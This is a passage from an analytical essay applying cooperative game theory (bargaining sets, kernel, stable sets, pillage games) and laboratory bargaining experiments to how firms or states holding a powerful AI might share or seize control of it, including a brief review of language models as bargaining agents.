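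A coalition lasts only if no part of it could remove the rest and then last itself. We can therefore work out which coalitions last by starting with the smallest. A single player always lasts. A pair lasts if the two players have exactly equal power, because neither can remove the other. Otherwise, the stronger player has more than half of the pair's power and removes the weaker.

Suppose three holders each have power 1. Any two have 2 of the 3 units, and the pair lasts because its members are equal. Two holders therefore seize control and get half each, instead of the 1/3 each would get if all three stayed.

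With powers of 3, 4 and 5, every pair again has a majority, but no pair forms. If 3 and 4 removed 5, then 4 would remove 3. The holder with 3 units foresees this and refuses. For the same reason, neither 3 nor 4 would join 5. The strongest holder has only 5 of the 12 units and can't act alone, so all three stay, with shares of 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the example to four players, with results that are hard to guess from power alone:

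| Powers | Who ends up ruling | Their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two | 1/2 each |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 4/21, 1/3, 10/21 |

A newcomer with power 10 is stronger than any two of the players with 3, 4 and 5, so no two of them can safely rule with the newcomer. Together those three have 12 of the 22 units, so they remove the newcomer. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that players may want to give up some of their power to make themselves acceptable. If the newcomer kept only 2 units, the group with powers 2, 3 and 4 would have 9 of the 14 units, and no member could remove the other two. This is the weakest group that could win and last, so its members would get larger shares than in any other such group. The newcomer would get 2/9 instead of nothing.

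Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Suppose a coalition needs more than 60 per cent of the remaining power to remove another holder. If three holders have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest together have 75 per cent and can remove the third. The stronger of the two then has only 5 of the remaining 9 units, about 56 per cent, so it can't remove its partner. Under a simple majority rule it could, so the higher threshold lets the two trust each other enough to take power together.

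The prediction for three equals holds only if they are exactly equal. If their powers were 1, 1.01 and 1.02, the weaker member of any pair would expect to be removed next, so all three would stay. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that ruling groups of three should be more common than ruling pairs. A contract can make votes or cryptographic keys exactly equal, but computing power, money and armed force almost never are. Which prediction applies to the holders of an AI therefore depends on whether one of them could remove another by votes or would need these other resources.

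### When the prize is itself a source of power

In Jordan's pillage games (2006), a player's power can grow with what the player has already taken. This seems to fit an AI whose users could turn its output into money or influence. In the simplest version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, and it can take from others who together have less.

With three players, Jordan's only stable set consists of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the same shares in other orders. The last division may not last if the players look ahead. A, who has 1/2, can take B's quarter while C stands aside, then use the resulting 3/4 to take C's quarter. Dutta and Vohra show that if bystanders stay out, only the divisions with one owner or two equal owners form a farsighted stable set. Jordan argues that C should foresee this and side with B at the start. Together they have 1/2, as much as A, so A can't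 take from either.

In the majority version of the game, larger coalitions win and wealth only breaks ties. Rowat and Kerber (2014) report in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* that this version has a single stable set, which consists of the three half-and-half splits. The fixed-share sets are no longer stable because they leave A and B free to divide the remainder. If A has 0.2 and B has 0.7, B is now stronger and can take A's share, so one member of the set dominates another.

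Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, also give each player a fixed strength, which is added to their wealth to determine their power. When the core is empty, the half-and-half splits are still the only possible stable set. Unequal strengths don't give stronger players larger shares, but they can prevent any stable set from existing. Suppose A and B have half each and C has nothing. If C's strength exceeds B's by more than half the prize, C can take B's half without help, and no stable set exists. Three holders of very different strength would then have no stable convention, although the even splits would remain stable if the difference were small.

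### A counteroffer that comes too late

Our conclusions about the bargaining set and the kernel are inferences, not results from these papers. A counterobjection deters a threat only if the partner can still make the counterobjection after the objectors have acted.

Suppose A and B share control of the AI equally, and A offers C 0.45 and would keep 0.55. Under the bargaining set, this objection fails because B can offer C half and keep the other half. But if A and C take command and immediately revoke B's access, B can no longer make that offer. A's objection then succeeds, and so does every other objection. A division could last only if nobody had an objection to it, but the core of the majority game is empty, so someone always does.

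The kernel has the same weakness. It balances A's threat to leave for C against B's threat to do the same, but if the change is final, only one of them can carry out the threat. Equal surpluses measured beforehand don't protect whoever moves second. Each partner has a reason to approach C first, and the kernel doesn't account for the order in which they act.

The reasoning behind stable sets also fails when a seizure of control is final. Under the half-and-half convention, B refuses C's offer of 0.6 because it fears that A and C will then form a coalition without it. If B and C can shut A out permanently, C has no other partner, and B can keep the 0.6. A chain of farsighted moves also ends with that deal.

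Two parties that take command together may still have to fear each other. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, this fear alone keeps parties with power 3, 4 and 5 together, and it depends on their relative power, not on anyone's counteroffer. The fear also makes promised shares doubtful. If C joins A for a share of 0.45 and A can remove C the following week, C should treat that share as worthless.

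The argument weakens where exclusion can be undone. A firm that loses access to a jointly owned commercial model may be able to go to court or license a rival model, and its former partners may need it again next year. Forethought's speculative scenario, in which one project disarms every rival, is the opposite extreme. The bargaining set and the kernel are better forecasts in the commercial case, because a rejected partner there still has something to offer.

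Time before the seizure can have the same effect. If C tells B about A's offer before signing, B can match it while B's signature still counts, so A gains nothing by approaching C. A consortium could make this more likely by delaying any change of command until the end of a notice period, during which every holder can make offers to the others. This works only if the new majority can't use the AI to get around the rule before the period ends.

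## What if the parties must choose one objective instead of dividing a prize?

The holders of an AI can't divide every decision about it. Suppose firms A, B and C have built a powerful model and must choose one release policy: publish the model for anyone to use, license it to customers, or keep it secret. Any two firms can decide for all three, and the firms can't pay one another for votes. The table shows what each policy is worth to each firm, on a scale from 0 for the firm's worst policy to 1 for its best.

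| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Licensing | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Secrecy | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

This is a game without transferable utility. The firms can't transfer benefits to one another, so a single total can't describe what a coalition can secure. The characteristic function instead gives the lists of payoffs that a coalition's members can guarantee themselves. Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter (2007), in *Bargaining Sets of Majority Voting Games*, work out these payoffs for majority votes over a finite number of policies. A majority can guarantee its members whatever any one policy gives them. Each voter gets zero from their worst policy, and everyone gets zero if no majority agrees. A group with half the votes or fewer can't guarantee any member more than zero, because everyone else may vote for that member's worst policy. The paper's results depend only on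 how voters rank the policies, so a middle choice could be worth any amount between 0 and 1.

### Why no policy is stable

A and B prefer publishing to licensing, A and C prefer licensing to secrecy, and B and C prefer secrecy to publishing. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one, so the core is empty.

There is no stable set of policies either. A set of two policies fails because one of them beats the other. A set of one fails because it leaves another policy unbeaten. Publishing, for example, beats licensing but not secrecy. When the same firms divide a prize, the three half-and-half splits form a stable set because none of them dominates another. That doesn't work here because the three policies do beat one another and the firms have no other options.

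A cycle of four policies is different. Suppose four firms hold the AI, any three can decide, and they rank policies 1 to 4 as follows:

- A: 1, 2, 3, 4
- B: 2, 3, 4, 1
- C: 3, 4, 1, 2
- D: 4, 1, 2, 3

Policy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, each by three votes to one. The core is empty, but policies 1 and 3 tie with each other, and each of the other two policies loses to one of them, so they form a stable set. Policies 2 and 4 form another for the same reason. *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences* (Muto, 1984) uses the fact that a cycle with an even number of policies has two stable sets and a cycle with an odd number has none.

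Whether such cycles can arise depends on the voting rule, and in particular on the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. For three firms deciding by majority, this number is three, because AB, AC and BC have no common member. It is also three in the apex game, and it is four when any three of four firms can decide. Nakamura proved in 1979 that some policy is unbeaten, whatever the rankings, exactly when there is a veto player or the list has fewer policies than this number. Muto proved that the same condition guarantees exactly one stable set. If two opposing camps can never both win, at least one stable set is also guaranteed when the number is even and the list has exactly that many policies.

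Three firms voting by majority are therefore guaranteed a stable choice only when there are two policies. Four firms that need three votes are guaranteed an unbeaten policy with three options and a stable set with four, but neither with five.

Anesi (2010), in *A New Old Solution for Weak Tournaments*, shows why such a set might last. Two candidates compete in an endless series of elections. The winner must keep the same policy until defeated, and the challenger can propose any other. If voters care enough about the future, the sets of policies that can last are exactly the stable sets. In the four-firm example, suppose policy 1 is in force and everyone expects only 1 and 3 to last. Three firms prefer policy 4 to policy 1, but they expect policy 3 to replace policy 4. D, one of the three, likes 4 best and 3 least, so it votes to keep policy 1, and policy 4 gets only two votes.

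### Bargaining sets for the policy cycle

The bargaining set of Aumann, Davis and Maschler, which contains an outcome if every objection to it has a counterobjection, gives an odd result for the three firms.

Suppose they agree on publishing. C can object against A by proposing secrecy to B, which is worth 1 to B and 1/2 to C. To counter, A must offer B at least 1. Only secrecy does that, and it gives A nothing, so A can't defend any positive payoff. If A had nothing, it could object against B by proposing licensing to C. B could match that offer only by proposing licensing too, which is B's worst policy. The same reasoning applies to the other two policies, so the only outcome left gives all three firms zero. It survives because a firm with nothing can answer any objection by standing alone, and because no policy would make all three better off.

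A payoff of zero for everyone could mean deadlock, or a policy whose winners give up all their benefit, since Holzman and colleagues allow voters to receive less than a policy provides. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show how the firms will choose a policy. It is also a poor forecast for three firms with a finished model, because any two of them could agree on something better for both.

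Adding a fourth policy can remove even this outcome from the bargaining set. Suppose the firms can also choose access for approved researchers only, which is worth 1/4 to each firm and is everyone's third choice. Deadlock is no longer in the set, because all three firms prefer research access to nothing. Research access isn't in the set either, because C can again object against A by proposing secrecy to B. Holzman and colleagues show that every other outcome is also excluded, so the bargaining set is empty. They prove that the bargaining set is never empty with three or fewer policies.

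Mas-Colell's bargaining set, in which whole coalitions object and any other coalition may counter, is more permissive. In the three-policy example, it allows publishing if A gives up half of its benefit, which leaves A and B with 1/2 each and C with nothing. If B and C object by proposing secrecy, A and C can counter with licensing, which gives A the 1/2 it already has and C more than secrecy would. If A kept its full benefit of 1, licensing would give A too little and the objection would stand. The bargaining set also allows licensing and secrecy on similar terms, so it doesn't identify which policy the firms will choose.

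Holzman and colleagues compare the sacrificed benefit to a voter's contribution to a candidate's campaign, which most legal systems allow even though they forbid payments to voters. A might similarly spend part of what it expects to gain from publishing on a campaign for it. Mas-Colell's bargaining set is never empty when there are five or fewer policies, but with six it can be empty even for four voters. It can also be empty with an odd number of voters, though Holzman and colleagues' proof uses at least 453 policies.

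Large electorates fare better in a simple random model where the list of policies is fixed and each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking possible. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the bargaining set of Aumann, Davis and Maschler is nonempty approaches one. This guarantees little about the outcome. In a large electorate every policy is almost certainly somebody's worst, and the proof uses this to show that a payoff of zero for everyone is in the set. Because the result holds only as the number of voters grows, a consortium with a handful of members can't count on the set being nonempty.

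Extra members can also make better outcomes possible. *Bargaining Sets of Voting Games* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2004), an earlier version of the same work, attributes the bleak result for three voters to a lack of partners for counterobjections. By one of its theorems, if nine firms held the AI, three with each ranking, the bargaining set would include publishing, with a payoff of 1/2 for each firm of A's and B's types.

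### Extending the kernel

The ordinary kernel is undefined here because it compares coalitions' excesses, and a coalition whose members can't transfer benefits to each other has no single total from which to calculate an excess.

*Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, by Serrano and Shimomura, extends the kernel by replacing the one-for-one rate of transfer with the rate at the current payoffs, which is how much one partner must lose for another to gain slightly while everyone else's payoff stays fixed. Each partner's gain is still measured from their fallback. Two partners are in balance if giving up 1 per cent of one's gain adds 1 per cent to the other's. With transferable utility, this gives the ordinary kernel. If only unanimous agreement produces anything and the possible payoffs form a convex set, it gives John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution.

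The extended kernel can be empty, so *A Comparison of the Average Prekernel and the Prekernel* (Serrano and Shimomura, 2001) compares it with a looser version, in which a player's imbalances with different partners need only cancel out. The looser version has a solution in many more games, but it assumes that the set of payoffs is convex, meaning that the halfway point between any two possible outcomes is also possible.

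Neither theory fits a choice among three separate policies. No policy lies between publishing and licensing, so there is no local rate at which A's loss becomes C's gain.

### Lotteries and time-sharing

A lottery provides the missing halfway points. If the firms give each policy an equal chance, each firm expects (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2. Suppose that any two firms can replace this lottery with another. A could then gain 1/4 by leaving B and joining C, while B could gain 1/2 by leaving A and joining C. Because these gains differ, the equal lottery fails the kernel's test. But A has an equal advantage over C, so A's imbalances cancel out. The other firms' imbalances also cancel out, so the lottery passes the looser test.

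No lottery over secrecy, licensing and publishing is in the core, because every lottery gives at least one of these policies some chance, and some pair gains by moving that chance to another policy. A and C both gain by moving any chance of secrecy to licensing, A and B by moving any chance of licensing to publishing, and B and C by moving any chance of publishing to secrecy.

The result changes if a lottery needs the agreement of all three firms and a pair can impose only a single policy. Peleg and Sudhölter study voting rules that work this way for three voters. If every firm values its middle policy at less than half its best, the equal lottery is worth more to it than its middle policy. Any single policy gives at least one member of a pair no more than its middle value, so no pair will object to the lottery. If every firm values its middle policy at more than half its best, the bargaining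 set of Aumann, Davis and Maschler is empty. The lottery therefore works when the firms care more about getting their favourite policy than about avoiding their worst. They must also honour the draw, since B and C will want to reopen the decision if publishing wins.

Developers who train one language model on conflicting human preferences face a similar cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard training method, under ideal conditions, ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so all three policies in the cycle would tie. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies a different method that treats training as a contest between two players, each trying to produce the answer most people prefer. A single answer is an equilibrium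 only if it beats every other, and in a three-way cycle the equilibrium mixes all three. An equal mix can't be beaten more than half the time, but the core is stricter, requiring that no majority would gain by changing the probabilities.

The holders could also take turns, with each policy in force for a third of the time. As with lotteries, this is stable only if a majority can't take over the whole schedule. *Fair mixing* (2017) examines rules that in effect give each of n people a 1/n share of the decision, so if a tenth of the group want the same thing, they should like the outcome at least a tenth of the time. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) defines a matching version of the core, in which a group can redirect only its proportional share and must assume that everyone else's share will be used in the way that is worst for the group.

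Equal time passes this test in the example. A and B control two-thirds of the time. If they spend it on publishing, A is guaranteed 2/3 but B only 1/3, less than the 1/2 B has now. No use of their time guarantees them a total above 1, so they can't guarantee one of them more than 1/2 and the other at least 1/2. The same holds for the other pairs, and a single firm can guarantee itself only 1/3.

Taking turns requires policies that the holders can reverse. Once the firms publish the model, they can't return to secrecy the following year, so publishing would have to come last. A binding lottery doesn't have this problem because the firms carry out only one policy.

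### Side payments

If the firms can pay one another, and a unit in the table is worth the same amount of money to each of them, the policy problem becomes the majority game again, with a prize of 3/2 that any two firms can take. A and B can earn 3/2 together by publishing, A and C by licensing, and B and C by secrecy. All three together also earn 3/2, and one firm alone can secure nothing.

The core is still empty, but stable sets, the bargaining set and the kernel all give predictions again. If A and B publish, all three predict that A pays B 1/4, leaving each with 3/4, if we take the symmetric stable set. Adding research access no longer empties the bargaining set, because that policy is worth only 3/4 to the three firms together and they would never choose it.

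A could offer B computing time or support in a later vote instead of cash, but the prediction of equal halves assumes a one-for-one rate of exchange. Without such a rate, the theory no longer determines how much A should offer.

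## How do people divide the prize in laboratory majority games?

When players can divide a prize in any proportion, the stable set, the bargaining set and the kernel all make numerical predictions, which experimenters can test by paying people to bargain. Funaki and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the game between three equal firms, in which a pair could share 260 points and all three could share 300. In each round, the computer chose one member of each group to propose a coalition and a division of its points. If everyone who received the offer accepted, the round ended. If anyone refused, the computer chose a new proposer from the other two members. The 108 participants each played 20 rounds, in groups that changed every round.

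Of the 720 groups, 623 (more than 86 per cent) ended with a pair sharing the prize, 96 with all three sharing it, and one without an agreement. Three-way agreements outnumbered pairs in the first round, but pairs were ahead by the second and became steadily more common. Proposing equal thirds was risky because it offered each partner 100 points when each could get 130 in a pair, and a partner who refused might make the next proposal and leave the original proposer out.

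Pairs most often split the prize in half, and groups of three most often split it into equal thirds. Few pairs split equally in the first round, but more than 80 per cent did by the last. In the version that guaranteed every participant 100 points, every pair split equally in the last round. Pairs also made up 95 per cent of agreements in that version, compared with 78 per cent in the basic version. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still earn something.

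Experienced players came close to the equal shares that the bargaining set and the kernel both predict, so the game can't show which theory is better. It also can't show that players reasoned as either theory assumes, because players couldn't win a partner away with a counteroffer once that partner had accepted.

### A stable set with bargaining costs

The symmetric stable set fits less well. Its divisions use all 300 points, but most groups settled on (130, 130, 0) and left 40 points unclaimed. In the original theory, all three players would abandon that division because (140, 140, 20) gives each of them more.

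Funaki and colleagues therefore add a cost for agreement among three people, who need more time and discussion than two. A three-way agreement can now overturn a division only if everyone would still gain after the cost is subtracted from the 300 points. A cost of at least 40 leaves no more than 260 points, and A and B already have that much, so all three can't gain. The paper sets the cost as high as a pair's whole worth, but 40 points is enough here. The first proposals in the experiment suggest that such a cost exists. Participants rejected 38 per cent of three-way proposals in the basic version and 65 per cent in the other, compared with 22 and 17 per cent of proposals for a pair.

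The cost alone doesn't protect (130, 130, 0). Under the original definition, A and C could still impose (140, 140, 20), because it gives them only 160 points together and they can secure 260. But B's 140 points are available only if B signs too. Funaki and colleagues fix this with a stronger rule that lets a pair impose only a division of its own 260 points, with nothing for the outsider.

With both changes, the even pair splits survive, but so do many three-way divisions, including (140, 140, 20). The paper explains why people chose the pair splits by comparing how much each division can overturn. The even pair splits can overturn most three-way divisions, while the three-way divisions in the stable set can't overturn any. Funaki and colleagues devised this explanation to account for their own results, so it still needs a test on new data.

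### When a majority can reopen the deal

In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), players could propose or accept a division at any time, so any two could replace an existing agreement. The 72 participants played 20 rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. A group earned 12 points for every second in which at least two members had selected the same division on their screens, and a round ended after 30 seconds of agreement. The table shows how groups spent the last ten rounds.

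| Division | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, 6 points each | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Two players, unequal shares | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Three players, 4 points each | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Three players, unequal shares | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

Players did cycle through offers, as the empty core implies. An even split between two players had only a 52 per cent chance of lasting another second. When it broke up, the next agreement usually included the outsider, and about half of these new deals gave the partner who had switched a larger share than the newcomer. When an uneven pair broke up, the outsider most often made a deal with the partner who had the smaller share, as the reasoning behind the symmetric stable set suggests.

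Groups spent about half their time at even pair splits and equal thirds, the divisions that the bargaining set and the kernel predict. Tremewan and Vanberg count 86 per cent of the time as consistent with cooperative theory as a whole, but this includes uneven pair splits, which meet only the weak requirement that no part of the existing coalition could do better by itself. Groups often reached the predicted divisions but, except for equal thirds, didn't stay at them for long.

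Most players thought only one move ahead. In the last ten rounds, 87 per cent of offers and 78 per cent of acceptances gave the person who made them at least as much as before. Tremewan and Vanberg estimated what each position would earn over the following seconds. In almost every case, the position that paid more at once also paid more in the long run, so players had little reason to accept the temporary losses that farsighted players sometimes would.

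It is harder to explain with these theories why equal thirds lasted, because any two players could have gained by leaving. Women chose equal thirds more often, as did participants who scored high on agreeableness in a personality test. People who said they avoided risks spent a larger share of their clicks on it, perhaps because they noticed that it lasted.

### Unequal partners

In games between unequal players, the theories predict unequal shares. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, gave 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo ten games in which A was always the strongest player and C the weakest. All three players together could share 120 points, and the amount each pair could share varied from game to game. Groups had five minutes, and anyone could make an offer at any time. Nobody could accept an offer until it had been on the screen for 15 seconds,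 which gave the others time to make a counteroffer, as a notice period would give holders.

The core was empty in five of the ten games. All three players shared the prize in 82 of 600 groups when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 when it was not. In the game with the largest core, all three shared in 109 of 120 groups. Part of the difference may simply be because, in four of the five games with an empty core, A and B could earn all 120 points without C and so had nothing to gain by including C. When the core was not empty and all three players shared, about 65 per cent of the divisions were in the core.

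Pairs tended to divide the points in A's favour, as the bargaining set predicts, but less unequally than it predicts. In one game, A and B could earn 120 points together, A and C 100, and B and C 30. The bargaining set gives A 95 points, leaving 25 for B or 5 for C, depending on A's partner. Across the ten games, it gives A between 54 and 80 per cent of the joint earnings when A pairs with B, and A actually averaged between 50 and 70 per cent. When A paired with C, the predicted share ranged from 65 to 95 per cent, and A typically received between 60 and 80 per cent.

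B and C rarely formed a pair and seemed to overlook that option when they competed for A. This should have made A even stronger, since B and C then had nobody else to turn to. A still received less than the bargaining set predicts, so something other than the players' alternatives must have limited A's share.

Shinoda and Funaki conclude that neither the stable set nor the bargaining set nor the nucleolus explains their results. They prefer the equal division core, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. It applies the core's test but counts only threats in which a coalition would divide its worth equally. So A can insist on half of what A and B could earn together, and C has to offer more to win A over. About nine in ten pairs of A and C did give A more. The equal division core includes 95 per cent of the agreements between A and B, but only about half of those between A and C.

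Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, tested the nucleolus in a game where no group could earn points without player A. In Zurich, 144 participants bargained in groups of three by unrestricted chat for five minutes a round. All three players together earned 100 points, while A and one partner earned 10, 30 or 90, depending on the version. The table compares A's average payoff with the nucleolus and with the Shapley value, which pays each player the average amount they add when players join in random order.

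| Worth of A and one partner | Nucleolus: A's share | Shapley value: A's share | A's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 37 | 34 |
| 30 | 33 | 43 | 35 |
| 90 | 90 | 63 | 41 |

The nucleolus correctly predicts that A's position improves only when A can credibly leave one partner out, but it greatly overstates the improvement. In the third version, A could earn 90 points with either partner, and every division in the core gives A at least 80. No participant in A's role got that much, and the most common result was an equal three-way split. A got high payoffs in some rounds, but only by excluding one of the other two.

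In a fourth version, two players could together earn all 100 points and the third added nothing. The nucleolus gives the third player nothing, but participants gave this player 20 points on average. The kernel gives nothing to a holder without a vote, which looked like an advantage over the bargaining set, but people sometimes give such a partner a share.

Fallbacks also affect who is left out, which the theories can't predict when players are equal. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reviews experiments in which the three players would receive different amounts if talks failed. Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) found that proposers slightly preferred the partner with the lowest fallback. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) found that proposers more often excluded the player with the higher fallback. A holder with a good fallback may therefore be left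 out, since others would have to offer it more to join.

### The apex game

The theories' predictions differ more clearly in the apex game. When A, the large player, pairs with a small one, the kernel gives A half of the prize, the stable set built from prices gives A two-thirds, and the bargaining set allows anything in between.

Experimenters have studied coalition games since the 1950s, and Maschler reported an experiment in 1965. Lu and Stancsics note that early studies mostly tested solution concepts and differed greatly in which ones they supported. For example, Tremewan and Vanberg cite one study from the 1970s that favoured the bargaining set and another that favoured the core. Tremewan and Vanberg also note that talkative and aggressive people did better in face-to-face bargaining, which is one reason to have participants bargain anonymously by computer.

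Horowitz and Rapoport (1972), in *Test of the Kernel and Two Bargaining Set Models*, ran several apex games on computers with twelve groups of four or five players. They compared the kernel, the ordinary bargaining set and the competitive bargaining set, a narrower version in which a partner can threaten with several offers at once. Suppose A and B split the prize, with A getting x and B getting 1 − x. A can offer C and D each just under 1 − x and still gain slightly by joining with either one. B can win without A only by recruiting both C and D, so B must match both offers and still keep 1 − x. That takes 3(1 − x) in total, which is more than the prize if x is below 2/3. The ordinary bargaining set already rules out any x above 2/3, so the competitive version gives A exactly 2/3.

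Horowitz and Rapoport rejected the kernel based on these outcomes, which supported both versions of the bargaining set. The outcomes also varied with the number of players, which is further evidence against the kernel because its prediction for A and one small partner doesn't depend on that number. With five players, the bargaining set lets A take up to three-quarters of the prize, and the competitive version predicts exactly three-quarters. The order in which players could communicate also affected the outcomes, and none of the three theories takes it into account.

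Kahan and Rapoport (1979), in *The Influence of structural relationships on coalition formation in four-person apex games*, studied the four-player case. Eight groups of four played eight versions of the game twice each, for 128 plays in all. In half the versions, coalitions that included A earned more, which made A stronger. The versions also differed in what players earned outside a coalition, so the small players didn't always have equal alternatives.

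The competitive bargaining set was a good first approximation to how players divided the winnings, though some differences remained. Player A joined more coalitions when A's position was strong. Kahan and Rapoport had expected the small players' outside earnings to matter as well, but found no effect. After examining the bargaining records, they concluded that a complete theory would have to include psychological factors that existing models left out.

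In these two studies, the larger player usually got more than an even split, as both the competitive bargaining set and the price-based stable set predict. The studies covered only 20 groups, though, and running the games by computer may have influenced the result. In Coalitions, the programs used to run the earliest computer-based experiments, players sent messages in a fixed order, and everyone had to accept and then ratify an agreement. Rules like these give a threatened partner time to reply, which members of a consortium might not have.

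The small players can also unite against A instead of competing to be A's partner. In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, Pamela Oliver tested whether incentives aimed at individuals change how often the small players unite, and the results confirmed her predictions.

### Do people simply split equally?

Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation that requires no theory of stability. People may form the smallest group that can win and divide the prize equally, without considering anyone's threats. This would account for most of the agreements in the experiment by Funaki and colleagues.

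The apex results that led Horowitz and Rapoport to reject the kernel are also evidence against this explanation, because it makes the same prediction as the kernel for A and one small player. Michener, Yuen and Ginsberg (1977), in *A competitive test of the M1(im) bargaining set, kernel, and equal share models*, compared the explanations directly by having 180 people play in groups of three, in games with a non-empty core. A version of the bargaining set adjusted by Shapley's idea of fairness predicted payoffs better than the kernel or equal shares. Few outcomes fell in the core, which surprised them.

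Equal splitting also doesn't explain why Tremewan and Vanberg's groups spent slightly more time in uneven pairs than in even ones. The experiment by Lu and Stancsics poses the opposite problem, because the most common outcome was an equal split among all three players, even when A and one partner could have earned 90 of the 100 points.

The results make more sense if people start from equal division and depart from it when someone has a visibly better offer. In the Tokyo experiment, A and B often split their points equally although A was stronger, but C had to offer A more than an equal share to compete with B. Fairness may not be the only reason people start there. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* argues that people divide more equally when the strategic problem is complicated. Three or more holders usually face a complicated problem.

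In the majority game with equal holders, the bargaining set, the kernel, the symmetric stable set and the habit of sharing equally therefore all support the even pair split. A forecaster can be fairly confident of it without knowing which explanation is right. With unequal holders, the theories predict different shares from the habit of sharing equally, and actual shares tend to fall between the two.

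### Communication, repetition and stakes

Being able to talk makes people more inclusive. When Shinoda and Funaki added a chat window, groups were more likely to include all three players, even though participants sent few messages. A's average payoff fell by about 4 of the 120 points, while B and C each gained more than 3. Lu and Stancsics found even more equal division in their experiment, where participants used the chat heavily and often argued for fairness. Lu and Stancsics also cite a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth in which A needed only one of two partners and a pair earned as much as all three, so the core gives A everything. A's share was close to the Shapley value of two-thirds, and it fell when the players could communicate more.

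Repeated play can lead players to exclude someone or to include everyone. Funaki and colleagues reshuffled their groups after every round, and participants learned to exclude someone. John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2012) kept the same people in the same roles throughout, using the ten games that Shinoda and Funaki later adopted. Shinoda and Funaki report that nearly all of these groups included all three players, and that more than half of the groups that included everyone divided the points equally. A player who took too much could expect punishment in later rounds.

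The procedure also differed, because the players in Nash's experiment voted for one of themselves, who then divided all the points. Shinoda and Funaki tested repetition separately by keeping some groups together while still rotating the roles. Keeping groups together substantially increased how often all three players agreed when they could chat, but had no clear effect when they couldn't. Some of the groups that stayed together used the chat to plan for later rounds. Shinoda and Funaki therefore attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the procedure.

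Holders of a shared AI who meet every year are more like these fixed groups than like strangers who meet once. But the comparison fails if one decision is final, because nobody can punish the winners afterward.

The experiments used small stakes, so they are little evidence of how people would divide a very valuable prize. Komorita and Kravitz (1978), in *Some tests of four descriptive theories of coalition formation*, found a negligible difference between students who played a five-player game for small sums of money and students who played for points. Funaki and colleagues call the version with the guaranteed 100 points the high-stakes one, but the guarantee didn't change the amount players bargained over. In Tokyo, the average participant took home about 13 dollars. Tremewan and Vanberg's groups divided 36 euros. People who give up a few euros to be fair might not give up control of a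 valuable AI for the same reason.

According to Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, the timing of parties' commitment to a coalition is also crucial to whether payoffs reflect a party's ability to form different majorities or its share of the votes.

### Language models as players

Firms and states may send AI agents to bargain for them, so it matters whether language models divide a prize as people do. The published experiments come close to the majority game but do not quite test it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, describe coalition formation as missing from earlier research on language models. In their 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, the models reached groupings that no single model had an incentive to leave in 73 per cent of cases when a prompt guided them through comparing coalitions,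 and in 42 per cent with a standard prompt. However, each group's worth was divided equally by rule, so the models had no shares to negotiate.

Other studies let language models negotiate, but in different games. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the same three-player trading game. The models achieved 62 per cent of the possible surplus and the people 59 per cent. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) used a six-party negotiation. A deal needed acceptance from five parties, including two named ones, so those two had vetoes. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer couldn't follow the game's format.

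How a language model divides a prize may also depend on its opponent. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. The models differed from one another, but their choices were predictable from the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. People also adjust to their opponent. In one game covered by *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare models with human players, people played closer to the theoretical equilibrium against language models than against other people. If the same happened in a majority game, human negotiators might be less inclined to split equally with an AI agent than with a person.

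## How do coalition governments divide control over ministries?

Coalition governments divide control, which is closer to what the joint holders of an AI would share than the small sums of money that participants divide in laboratory games. When no party has a majority in parliament, several parties usually govern together and share out the ministries, which political scientists call portfolios. The party that runs a ministry largely decides which proposals in its area go forward. A majority in parliament can remove the government by a vote of no confidence, so each partner knows that another may leave for a better offer.

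### Gamson's law

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners divide their rewards in proportion to what each contributes. In a parliament, parties contribute seats, so a party with a third of the government's seats would get a third of its ministries. Political scientists call this Gamson's law.

The bargaining set and the kernel use seat counts only to determine which coalitions can win. Suppose party A has 45 of 100 seats, B has 40 and C has 15, and there are 20 ministries. Any two parties have a majority, so under both theories this is the majority game with three equal players.

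| Government | Gamson's law | Bargaining set and kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 10.6, B 9.4 | 10 each |
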